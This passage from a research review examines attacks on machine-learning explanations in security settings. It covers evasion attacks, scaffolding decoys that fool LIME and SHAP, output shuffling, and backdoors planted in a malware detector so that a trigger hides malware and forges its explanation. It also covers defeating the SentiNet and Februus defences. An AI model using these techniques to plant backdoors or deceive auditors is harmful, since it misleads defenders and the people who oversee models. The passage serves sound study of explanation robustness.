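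Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, applied five explanation methods to random forests that classify Android malware. On a scale from 0 to 1, different methods' explanations for the same app overlapped by less than 0.3 on average. They also concluded that nearly all the methods are "fragile to be attacked by small perturbations". They tested this by comparing apps from the same malware family and counting the natural differences between them as the perturbation. In one example, a method called LORE gave two apps from the same family explanations with no feature in common, while the first app's explanation overlapped by 0.8 with that of an app from another family. This shows that the explanations are erratic, but nobody had altered either app to mislead the method, and two apps from the same family may differ in many features.

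Part of the cause is that features depend on one another. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, examined detectors that inspect Windows programs without running them. These detectors use features such as the mix of byte values, the text strings in the file and the functions it imports. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, changes many of these features at once. SHAP software often treats them as independent, so it scores files that could not exist. An alternative, conditional SHAP, fills in missing values with ones that fit the known features, but it gives credit to features that the classifier never uses.

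Suppose a detector relies only on a measure of how random the bytes look, which raises the score by 0.6. If two other features contain exactly the same information, conditional SHAP gives each of the three an attribution of 0.2. In general, when $m$ features carry the same information, the one the detector uses gets $1/m$ of its proper credit. Mohseni and colleagues confirmed this by adding redundant features to a standard malware dataset. This shifted credit away from the features in use at close to the predicted rate, without changing the detectors' accuracy.

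An explanation may look stable because it was built from impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues paired three kinds of classifier with four intrusion datasets, and in six of the twelve pairings standard LIME returned the same top features in every run. When they made LIME draw more realistic copies of the input and repair any that broke the rules, the average overlap in those six cases fell to 0.575. Because they made both changes at once, either could have caused the fall.

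### A reported success and a failed reimplementation

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) reported in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* that an attacker can mislead gradient-based explanations on security data without access to the classifier's internals. They tested a dual version and a prediction-preserving version of their attack on three datasets.

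*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) describes an attack that uses a small dataset to estimate what normal inputs and explanations look like, then searches for the smallest change that moves the explanation towards a chosen target while keeping the input looking normal. For the version that leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, the paper cites the original result, a success rate of at least 0.975 on 1,000 samples from the DREBIN Android malware dataset.

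The original work came without code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the attack from its description. They tested it on 50 samples from each of four datasets, which cover phishing addresses, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. The classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer. They counted an attempt as successful if the verdict stayed the same and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new explanation and the target was below 0.05. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

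The attack failed on every sample from three of the datasets and succeeded on four of the 50 online shops (8%). It was also slow, taking almost two hours for the 50 shops and 22 hours for the 50 malware samples.

In the one success that Mia and Pritom illustrate, the attack had changed the length of the shop's domain name and the length of its top-level domain to fractional numbers. A domain name cannot have a fractional number of characters, so no real shop could have these features. The ranking of the features had hardly changed either. Mia and Pritom measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

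$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moved. A value of 1 means that the order did not change at all. The successful attack scored 0.975. With ten features, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours would give about the same score, so an analyst would have seen almost the same ranking as before.

The other input-only attack targets SHAP. It repeatedly mutates the input and keeps the versions whose attributions are closest to a target in both size and order. It did little better than the first attack. In the illustrated case, a malware sample, the rank correlation was 0.923, and most of the movement was among features near the bottom of the ranking. In the other cases, the correlation was between 0.946 and 1. Some of the altered features had values far higher than any in the original data.

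The illustrated case was perhaps hard for the attacker because the classifier was a logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final step that turns the score into a probability. If SHAP explains the score before that step and treats the features as independent, each attribution is $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The attacker can then change an attribution only by changing the feature itself. But the attack also failed on boosted trees and neural networks, which are not linear. In the same study, attacks that tampered with the model or the explanation software worked much better.

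Bad luck cannot explain the failed reimplementation, since an attack that worked 97.5% of the time would almost never fail 50 times in a row, so the two experiments must have differed in some way. Mia and Pritom may have made a mistake, or the original description may have left out an important detail. Their data also gave the attacker far fewer features to change. None of it came from DREBIN, which has thousands of features. They had removed features that correlated with others, which left between 8 and 29 per dataset, and they allowed changes only to numerical ones. The online shop data had only three of those. Kuppa and Le-Khac's success rates also depend on a predefined threshold, as DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in an overview of ways to evaluate explanations. A looser threshold would count more attempts as successes.

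The failure makes 0.975 a poor guide to security data in general, though it doesn't refute the original result on DREBIN. It also suggests that the published description isn't enough for an outsider to get the attack working on a new detector.

### Verdicts that hold while attributions drift

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) instead ran ordinary evasion attacks and measured the effect on both the verdicts and the explanations.

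The experiments used four datasets. One describes phishing web addresses with 48 features. UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT record network traffic with 43 and 10 features respectively, and HIKARI-2021 records encrypted traffic with 83. A random forest and an XGBoost classifier were trained on each dataset, and a small neural network was also trained on the first two. Every feature was rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker could change each one by at most $\varepsilon$, for ten values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.30.

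Their robustness index is the classifier's average accuracy over this range:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A classifier that stays 98% accurate throughout scores 0.98.

They attacked the neural network with two methods that use its gradients. FGSM moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and PGD takes many smaller steps. Gradients are useless against trees, so there they used three attacks that only query the classifier:

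- ZOO estimates the gradient. It changes one feature slightly, checks how much the error changes, and repeats this for the other features.
- Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that increase the error.
- HopSkipJump sees only the final label. It searches for the boundary between the two classes and tries to cross it close to the original input.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
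|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
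| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Square Attack lowered XGBoost's index on the phishing data from 0.980 to 0.362. The model would have seemed almost invulnerable if it had been tested with ZOO alone.

ZOO fails because a tree's output changes in steps. For example, the port-scan tree checks whether a host opened more than 100 connections in a minute. If a host opened 120, ZOO lowers the count very slightly, finds that the error is exactly the same, and estimates a gradient of zero. The same happens for nearly every feature, so ZOO can't determine which direction to move in, and its changes are effectively random noise. Square Attack makes larger jumps, some of which cross a threshold. Letting ZOO take 200 steps instead of 20 on the phishing data didn't help, as XGBoost's index stayed at exactly 0.920 on the smaller sample used for that test. Random forests also have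 stepped outputs, but averaging many trees makes the steps finer, so ZOO can estimate some useful gradients.

The neural network results can mislead in a similar way. PGD should be a stronger attack than FGSM, yet on the phishing data the index was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the permitted maximum. The paper's explanation is based on an incorrect total of 0.30. With larger steps, PGD was stronger than FGSM.

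ZOO's failed attacks still changed the explanations. Rajhans and Khawarey computed TreeSHAP attributions for each input before and after the attack and averaged the absolute change over all features and test inputs. Call this average drift $\bar D(\varepsilon)$. Their explainability stability index is

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

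Higher scores are supposed to mean more stable explanations. Under the ZOO attack, XGBoost scored 0.111 on the phishing data and the random forest scored 0.287. XGBoost also scored lower than the random forest on the other three datasets. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead the explanation, and that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile than a random forest's.

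The first conclusion is right in the narrow sense that the attributions moved while the verdicts held. But the index doesn't show how far the attributions moved, because it divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum. If the drift grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the index is 0.5 whether the attributions changed enormously or by a millionth. If the drift jumps to its maximum at the first of the nine non-zero values of $\varepsilon$ and stays there, the index is $1/18$, or 0.056, the lowest score possible when drift never decreases. XGBoost scored exactly 0.056 on HIKARI-2021. The smallest change therefore moved its attributions about as far as they ever moved, but the score doesn't show whether that was far enough for an analyst to notice. The index also ignores the order of the features, which an analyst is likely to look at first.

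The comparison between models is weaker still. When Rajhans and Khawarey recomputed the index under Square Attack, the random forest still scored better on two datasets, but the models tied on NF-ToN-IoT and XGBoost scored better on HIKARI-2021. They attribute the reversal to the normalisation, because XGBoost's drift on HIKARI-2021 was about ten times larger than the random forest's but grew more gradually. Even the raw drifts are hard to compare, they acknowledge, because TreeSHAP measures a random forest's attributions in probabilities and XGBoost's in log-odds, which have no upper limit. The ordering under ZOO also varied with the random seed, and held in only three of five runs on NF-ToN-IoT. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack is much more consistent, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset and barely varying between runs.

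All five attacks changed features without checking that the result was possible. The paper describes the phishing features as having two or three possible values. Moving such a feature to another permitted value takes a change of at least one standard deviation, but the attacker could change it by at most 0.30. Any change to one of these features therefore produced a value that no web address can have, the same problem Mia and Pritom found with domain lengths. Controlling the page doesn't help an attacker if no page has the required features, although Rajhans and Khawarey consider unconstrained changes reasonable for phishing because the attacker builds the page. They are more cautious about network traffic, accepting that some of the altered records could not come from any real connection.

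They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. For the tree-based models, they generated these inputs with Square Attack and enlarged the training set by a quarter. XGBoost's index on the phishing data rose from 0.372 in a fresh baseline run to 0.755, while its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the largest permitted change was still only 7%. On the phishing data, where the random forest was already fairly robust, its index fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. These comparisons cover only the classifications, so they don't establish whether the training also made the explanations more stable.

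### Attacks that respect the protocol

To deal with part of the validity problem, El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked a neural network for intrusion detection with FGSM and PGD, then repaired each altered record so that it obeyed the protocol rules. With changes of up to 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, the repair lowered the success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% for FGSM and from 74.6% to 58.8% for PGD. More than half of the attacks still succeeded, even though they weren't designed to follow the rules. An attacker who searched only among valid records might do better.

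El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that the attributions shifted too. They compared attributions from before and after the attack by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Even the steadiest method, a version of DeepLIFT adapted to the protocol rules, averaged only 0.452 across all sizes of FGSM attack. This is better evidence of a large disturbance than the stability index, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on each model's own maximum.

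However, it is weaker evidence of a misleading explanation, because about half of the attacks at the middle setting changed the verdict, and a faithful explanation should change when the verdict does. Even if a record obeys the listed rules, real traffic may not be able to produce it, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that check to later work.

### Disturbing an explanation and choosing one

An outsider who can alter only a file or a stream of traffic can probably disturb an explanation. The attacks by Rajhans and Khawarey and by El-Mahmoud and colleagues did so without being designed to, and results on the repaired records suggest that simple validity rules don't prevent it. Forcing a particular explanation is much harder. Only Kuppa and Le-Khac report strong results for this on security data, and Mia and Pritom could not reproduce them on other data. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave attacks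 aimed at the explanation to future work.

Steering an explanation is most plausible against a detector like DREBIN, which has thousands of features that an attacker can switch on by adding harmless code. It seems much less plausible against an intrusion detector with a few dozen features constrained by protocol rules. A convincing demonstration would alter working malware without breaking it and show that the detector's explanation had moved to a target chosen in advance.

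Disturbing an explanation without steering it toward a particular result may still help an attacker, depending on the explanation method. If LIME's top features already change from run to run, an analyst has reason to distrust them, and a further disturbance adds little. TreeSHAP, however, always returns the same attributions for the same input, so an analyst who reruns it to check a disturbed explanation will get the same one again.

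## What changes when the model or explainer was tampered with beforehand?

An outsider who can only alter an input struggles to choose what a security explanation will show. This is much easier for someone who can change the classifier, its training data or the explanation software before the defender starts using them. Mia and Pritom tested four attacks of this kind on the same phishing, intrusion, malware and online-shop data on which the two input-only attacks had failed. Each attack is designed to hide one feature that the classifier relies on.

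These attacks come from research on discrimination, where the hidden feature is usually race or gender. In Mia and Pritom's phishing data, the hidden feature was whether a page uses HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Every benign page had HTTPS and only about half of the phishing pages did, so a classifier can score well by treating its absence as a sign of phishing. Phishers can easily set up HTTPS, so a buyer would want to know about this shortcut, but a vendor might prefer to hide it.

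### A decoy model for the explanation method

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a classifier are unrealistic. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with an attack called scaffolding. The attacker combines three models and presents them as one:

1. The true model, $f$, gives the verdicts that the attacker wants on real inputs.
2. A decoy, $\psi$, relies only on harmless features.
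3. A detector separates real inputs from an explanation method's copies. To train it, the attacker takes a sample of real inputs, alters them as LIME or SHAP would, and fits an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 trees.

The finished product is

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks like a copy}\end{cases}$$

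In an invented phishing case, a dishonest vendor sells a detector that scores web pages from 0 (benign) to 1 (phishing) using ten features. The true model gives 0 to every page hosted by one company, where the vendor's accomplices run their phishing pages. The decoy model uses only the length of the web address, scoring short addresses 0 and long ones 1. Half of all pages have short addresses, so the decoy's average score is 0.5.

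An accomplice sends out a link to a page with a short address. Because the page is real, the true model scores it, gives it a 0, and lets it through. An analyst then runs LIME, which makes copies of the page's features with random noise added. One copy has an address 23.7 characters long, and another has a value of 0.4 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. The detector recognises such copies and passes them to the decoy. LIME therefore fits its linear model to the decoy's scores, reports that the page is benign because its address is short, and gives the hosting company a weight near zero.

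SHAP is harder to fool, because its attributions must sum to the difference between the page's actual score and the average score. If the detector makes no mistakes, the true model is used only when all the features keep their real values. With $M$ features, the Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{M}$$

Both models score the accomplice's page 0, so the second term is zero. Address length gets an attribution of −0.5 and the host gets 0. If the page had a long address, the decoy would score it 1, and each of the ten features would get an extra −0.1. Address length would then get +0.4, and the host would get −0.1, the same as each of the other eight features. The host would still be well hidden, but the explanation would look odd because the top-ranked feature would count towards phishing on a page that the detector classifies as benign.

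Slack and colleagues tested scaffolding on criminal-justice and credit data, with true models that used only race or gender. LIME ranked the decoy's feature first for every test case in two datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. Under SHAP, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but in only 67% and 71% when the decoy combined two features. The LIME version of the attack matched the true model's output on every real input, while the SHAP version matched it on only 75% to 91%, probably because SHAP's copies are more realistic and the detector confused them with real inputs.

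Mia and Pritom reduced this drawback. They trained one detector on both kinds of copies. Their decoy was a working classifier that used every feature except the hidden one, so a real input that the detector misjudged still got a sensible verdict. Accuracy stayed close to the original, and the attack worked on all four datasets. In the data on fraudulent online shops, LIME always ranked the hidden feature third before the attack, but the attack pushed it out of the top five. SHAP had ranked it first in more than 60% of cases, and the attack moved it to lower ranks.

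### Three other ways to hide a feature

Scaffolding requires a sample of realistic data, but *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't. The attacker scores a batch of inputs with a model that ignores the hidden feature, then rearranges the scores to favour inputs with a certain value of that feature. Suppose two pages have scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for being benign, and only the second uses HTTPS. The attacker's code swaps the scores, so the second page now appears safe, but the average is still 0.5. Because Shapley values depend on averages, Yuan and Dasgupta could prove that the hidden feature's attribution is exactly zero. But SHAP software only estimates Shapley values, and they found that it can detect the shuffling to varying degrees.

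The shuffling attack has three variants. Swapping exchanges neighbouring scores in the ranked list, mixing uses a biased coin to favour one group, and dominance gives that group all the best scores. When Mia and Pritom tried them on an XGBoost phishing classifier, only swapping hid the influence of the HTTPS feature from SHAP. HTTPS had been the second most important feature, with a mean absolute attribution of 0.1, and swapping moved it to the bottom of the ranking with almost none. Swapping may have succeeded partly because neighbouring scores in a long list are usually close together, so there was less to hide. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) proposes newer shuffling attacks intended to leave fewer traces in SHAP's attributions.

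Scaffolding and shuffling both add code around the model, which an auditor with access to the whole product could find. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) introduced Makrut, which changes only the model's parameters. The attack works because LIME fits its linear model to the classifier's scores rather than its verdicts. A classifier that flags everything above 0.5 gives the same verdict at 0.51 and 0.99, so the attacker can retrain it to make its scores rise and fall with harmless features while staying on the same side of 0.5. One term in the training objective penalises wrong verdicts, and another penalises the distance between LIME's explanation and the one the attacker wants. Noppel also describes a version that needs only poisoned training data, in which the attacker adds suitably labelled inputs that resemble LIME's copies.

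On the intrusion data, Makrut cut the mean relevance of a failed-login feature from 0.35 to 0.14, which moved it from first place to third but did not hide it entirely. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that the classifier catches), fell from 82.13 to 76.89. A buyer who had measured the original classifier would probably notice that drop. On the other three datasets, F1 hardly changed.

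Biased sampling manipulates SHAP's background data, the inputs that supply values for absent features, without changing the model. In a linear model, a feature's attribution depends on how far its value is from its average in the background data, so whoever chooses that data influences every attribution. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) shows how to pick background samples that shrink one sensitive feature's average attribution while still resembling a fair sample.

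Mia and Pritom found the clearest effects with the SHAP versions for linear models and neural networks. With the tree version and the general-purpose kernel version, the hidden feature kept its importance and the importance of other features shifted unpredictably. With logistic regression on the intrusion data, they report a 200% reduction in the importance of the failed-login feature, meaning that its sign changed but its size did not. That could mislead a reader about the direction of the effect, but it does not make the feature look unimportant, which is the attack's purpose. Biased sampling also targets averages over many inputs, so it is more likely to mislead someone reviewing a whole model than an analyst investigating one alert. Mia and Pritom describe all four attacks as highly effective, but that description fits scaffolding better than the other three.

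### Backdoors that control the explanation

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a particular input pattern, called the trigger. An ordinary backdoor changes only the model's verdict, and explanations often reveal it by giving the trigger a high attribution. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained neural networks in which the trigger also controls the explanation.

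The attacker starts with a well-trained network and continues training it on a mixture of clean inputs and inputs that contain the trigger. For an input $x$ with label $y$, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal L(x,y;\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h_\theta(x),\,r_x\bigr)$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises the distance between the network's explanation, $h_\theta(x)$, and the attacker's target explanation for that input, $r_x$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. For clean inputs, the attacker uses the true label and the original network's explanation, so the network appears normal. For inputs with the trigger, a prediction-preserving attack keeps the true label and changes only $r_x$, while a dual attack changes both. An explanation-preserving attack changes the label and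 sets $r_x$ to the original network's explanation of the same input without the trigger.

After training, the attacker only has to add the trigger. By comparison, Noppel needed about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card to alter ten images individually so that they misled both the network and GradCAM, an explanation method related to CAM.

The main tests used the small CIFAR-10 photographs and a network that labelled 91.9% of them correctly. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. Noppel attacked plain gradients, GradCAM and Relevance-CAM, another relative of CAM. The ranges below cover all three methods and use squared error as the distance between explanations. The dual attack's target was a heatmap in the shape of a square.

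| Aim | Accuracy on clean images | Result on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | 91.3–91.7% | 81.6–89.3% still get the correct label |
| Dual | 91.7% | 100% get the attacker's label |
| Explanation-preserving | 90.9–91.6% | 99.8–100% get the attacker's label |

The lowest figure, 81.6%, comes from plain gradients, which were also the hardest explanations to forge. Attacks meant to invert the original explanation worked well on GradCAM and Relevance-CAM but not reliably on plain gradients. A single network could hold four triggers, each with its own explanation, and Noppel also trained networks that fooled all three methods at once.

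### Two defences that depended on honest explanations

The defences SentiNet and Februus use GradCAM to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the region that GradCAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images. If the region keeps changing the labels the network assigns to those images, it is probably a trigger. For comparison, SentiNet also pastes in random noise of the same shape and records the network's confidence.

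With an ordinary backdoor, the highlighted region overlapped the trigger by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an explanation-preserving backdoor, the overlap was at most 0.01, so SentiNet was testing the wrong part of the image. Noppel then trained a classifier on SentiNet's two measurements to tell images with the trigger from those without it. The classifier was 99% to 100% accurate for the ordinary backdoor and at most 65% accurate for the explanation-preserving one (guessing would give 50%). Each test used only 80 data points, so the 65% is imprecise, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

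Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content before the network classifies the image. This repair reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%. The explanation-preserving backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time both before and after the repair, which still lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.4% to 84.0%.

Both defences are meant for people who cannot be sure that their model is clean, yet both rely on explanations of that same model. An attacker who trained the model can therefore tamper with those explanations.

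### A backdoor in an Android malware detector

Noppel and colleagues (2022) also planted a backdoor in a detector that uses the DREBIN features. Their dual attack aimed to make malware pass as benign and the explanation list harmless features. They noted that preserving the explanation would make little sense here, because a benign verdict supported by malware features would look suspicious.

The dataset contained 129,728 apps, of which 116,993 were benign and 12,735 malicious. Noppel used 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. To imitate real use, Noppel trained and validated the detector on apps from 2014 or earlier and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector was a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Before the attack, it had an F1 score of 0.679, with a precision of 0.659 and a recall of 0.700.

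The trigger consisted of the ten web addresses that occurred least often in the training data. A malware author can add addresses to an app without affecting the rest of its code. The addresses don't have to exist, because DREBIN inspects apps without running them. This avoids most of the difficulty Pierazzi and colleagues described in turning changed features back into a working program, although Noppel doesn't report rebuilding and running the altered apps.

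For the target explanation, Noppel chose the ten features most common in benign apps. Training then continued for five more passes through the data, with plain gradients as the explanation method. Noppel repeated the attack ten times and averaged the results:

| Measure | Original detector, no trigger | Original detector, trigger | Backdoored detector, no trigger | Backdoored detector, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
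| F1 | 0.679 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| Precision | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.810 | 0.000 |

The addresses had almost no effect on the original detector, so they don't help malware evade detection by themselves. The backdoored detector classified essentially all malware with the trigger as benign, and the ten top-ranked features overlapped with the attacker's list by 99.9% on average. For apps without the trigger, the top ten overlapped with the original detector's by 88.3%.

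Without the trigger, an analyst checking the explanation for com.CatHead.ad, a malicious app in the study, would see permission to draw windows over other apps, a function that reads the phone's location from the mobile network, and a function that runs external commands. With the trigger, the analyst would instead see features that many harmless apps share, such as internet access and an entry in the phone's app menu.

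The backdoor left some traces in ordinary use. On apps without the trigger, the manipulated detectors had higher recall and lower precision than the original. They caught more malware and, going by the averages, raised about two thirds more false alarms. This is the opposite of favouring benign verdicts, which is how Noppel describes them. A buyer who had the original detector could notice the difference, but someone who bought only the backdoored one would see an F1 score that looked normal for this dataset. F1 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and a real attacker could release the best version.

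This is much stronger evidence of a steered explanation than any input-only attack on security data has produced. It covers one type of detector and one explanation method, and the apps are about a decade old. But the attack exploits how the network was trained, so using newer apps alone would probably not prevent it.

### Choosing the explanation later

With an explanation-aware backdoor, the attacker must choose the target explanation during training. In Noppel's composite attacks, the attacker chooses it later, for each input. The attacker first poisons a small part of the training data to create an ordinary backdoor that controls the verdict. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an input and slightly changes the other features until the explanation matches the target. The attacker no longer needs to control the training process, but does need full access to the finished model to calculate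 the changes.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the poisoned inputs made up 1% of the training data, and the attack produced the chosen label in every setting. When the attack targeted GradCAM and aimed for a normal-looking explanation, the forged heatmaps had a mean squared error of 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the trigger alone and 0.015 for an explanation-aware backdoor. In the same setting, the input-only attack ADV² produced the chosen label only 31% of the time, far below the success rates that Zhang and colleagues reported on larger photographs.

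The composite attack was less successful at steering GradCAM away from the trigger. When the target was a patch in the opposite corner of the image, pixels with more than 10% of the maximum relevance still covered an average of 39% of the trigger. These pixels covered all of the trigger with an ordinary backdoor and none of it with an explanation-aware one.

Noppel then tried the altered images on other networks that had the same kind of backdoor. The trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time, but the forged explanations did not carry over. An attacker who can poison the data but cannot inspect the resulting model therefore has only an ordinary backdoor, which explanations may expose. Noppel tested composite attacks only on images. On malware or network traffic, the second step would face the same obstacles as any input-only attack.

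### How a security buyer could be exposed

| Attack | What the attacker needs beforehand | What the attacker needs during use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Control of the code around the model, and a sample of realistic inputs | Nothing more |
| Output shuffling | Control of the code around the model | Several inputs scored together, and the hidden feature's value for each |
| Makrut | Control of the model's training, or of its training data in one version | Nothing more, except a trigger in the backdoor version |
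| Biased sampling | Control of SHAP's background data, and access to the model's scores | Nothing more |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | Control of the training process | The trigger |
| Composite attack | Control of a small part of the training data | The trigger, and full access to the model |

Noppel notes that an attacker could publish or sell a manipulated model online, break into a network and replace the existing model, or run a cloud service that trains models for clients. Poisoning data requires less access. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes how an attacker could upload a poisoned intrusion dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, host a fake copy of a well-known dataset, or bribe a company that labels data. It adds that planting a backdoor in an intrusion detector is considered difficult, though the damage could be severe.

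The company that supplies a model can also supply its explanations. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, provides SHAP explanations of a model's predictions (*XposedMIA*, 2026). Customers who get both from one company have no independent check on either. None of these studies documents a real supplier who tampered with explanations, but a supplier could have a commercial motive to hide a weakness such as the HTTPS shortcut. A backdoor is useful only to someone who can also put the trigger into later inputs, such as a malware author or an accomplice.

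Standard acceptance tests would probably miss most of these attacks, since nearly all keep accuracy close to normal. Running LIME or SHAP independently wouldn't expose scaffolding either, because the decoy is part of the product. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers a way to detect scaffolding. Buyers can rule out biased sampling by choosing the background data themselves. An explanation-aware backdoor is harder to rule out, because without the trigger the buyer sees normal verdicts and largely normal explanations.

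## How are decision trees and learned rules evaded, and what happens to their reasons?

Backdoors and decoy models can mislead post-hoc explanations. A decision tree's explanation is the path it follows to its decision, so an attacker who controls only the input has to change that path to change the explanation. The port scanner did this by slowing to 99 connections a minute.

### Why small changes work

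A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes, one per leaf, and every input in a box gets the same output. A large change to an input has no effect if the input stays in its box, but a tiny change that moves it into another box can reverse the classification. With a single tree, an attacker can find the smallest change that evades detection by hand, by adding up the changes needed to reach each benign leaf and choosing the leaf with the lowest total.

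An ensemble is harder to evade than a single tree because the input lands in one leaf of every tree and the model combines the leaves' outputs. The attacker needs one input that reaches a set of leaves whose combined output is benign. An ensemble of 300 trees with up to 256 leaves each has far too many combinations of leaves to try one by one.

Overlapping thresholds can also create glitches, which are narrow ranges where raising one feature moves the output sharply and raising it slightly more moves it back. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, found them in almost every model they examined. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy suddenly dropped and recovered as one measure of cell deformity rose, and three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. In a malware detector, a glitch could let an attacker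 evade detection by making a suspicious feature slightly more suspicious.

### The cheapest evasion as an integer programme

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to compute the cheapest evasion of an ensemble exactly. For an input $x$, the attacker wants

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x')\neq F(x)$$

where $F$ is the verdict and $d$ is the cost of the change, such as the number of altered features or the total amount of alteration. Only the thresholds matter to the model, so a finite set of yes-or-no variables can describe every input that it can tell apart. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear programme, in which the cost and the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programmes and prove that no cheaper solution exists.

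Here is an invented example with two trees whose scores are added, where a total above zero means "port scan":

- Tree A gives −1 if the host opens fewer than 100 connections a minute, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −3 if the host opens fewer than 60 connections a minute. Otherwise it gives +2 if the average connection lasts under a second, and 0 if it lasts longer.

A scanner that opens 120 half-second connections a minute scores 4. Suppose the attacker pays 1 for every connection per minute given up, and 10 to stretch the connections to a full second. Let $p_{100}$ and $p_{60}$ equal 1 if the new rate is below 100 and 60, and let $s$ equal 1 if the connections still last under a second. The variables $a_1,a_2$ and $b_1,b_2,b_3$ mark the leaf that the scanner reaches in each tree, in the order given above. The programme is

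$$\begin{aligned}\min\ & 21\,p_{100}+40\,p_{60}+10\,(1-s)\\ \text{subject to}\ & p_{60}\le p_{100}\\ & a_1=p_{100},\quad a_1+a_2=1\\ & b_1=p_{60},\quad b_2\le s,\quad b_3\le 1-s,\quad b_1+b_2+b_3=1\\ & -a_1+2a_2-3b_1+2b_2\le 0\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint ensures that a rate below 60 also counts as below 100. The next two lines make each tree use exactly one leaf, the one that matches the test results, and the last line requires the total to fall on the benign side.

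| Change | Total score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 99 connections a minute | 1 | 21 |
| Stretch connections to one second | 2 | 10 |
| Do both | −1 | 31 |
| Slow to 59 connections a minute | −4 | 61 |

The lowest-cost evasion makes both changes, for a total of 31. An attacker who tried only one change at a time would miss it and end up with a cost of 61. Kantchelian and colleagues note that further constraints can express dependencies between features, for example that exactly one feature in a group must be switched on.

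They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even finding any input that the trees classify differently, however large the change, is this hard. The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, in which a list of clauses must all be true, and builds one tree per clause. A tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the total can be positive only if the puzzle has a solution.

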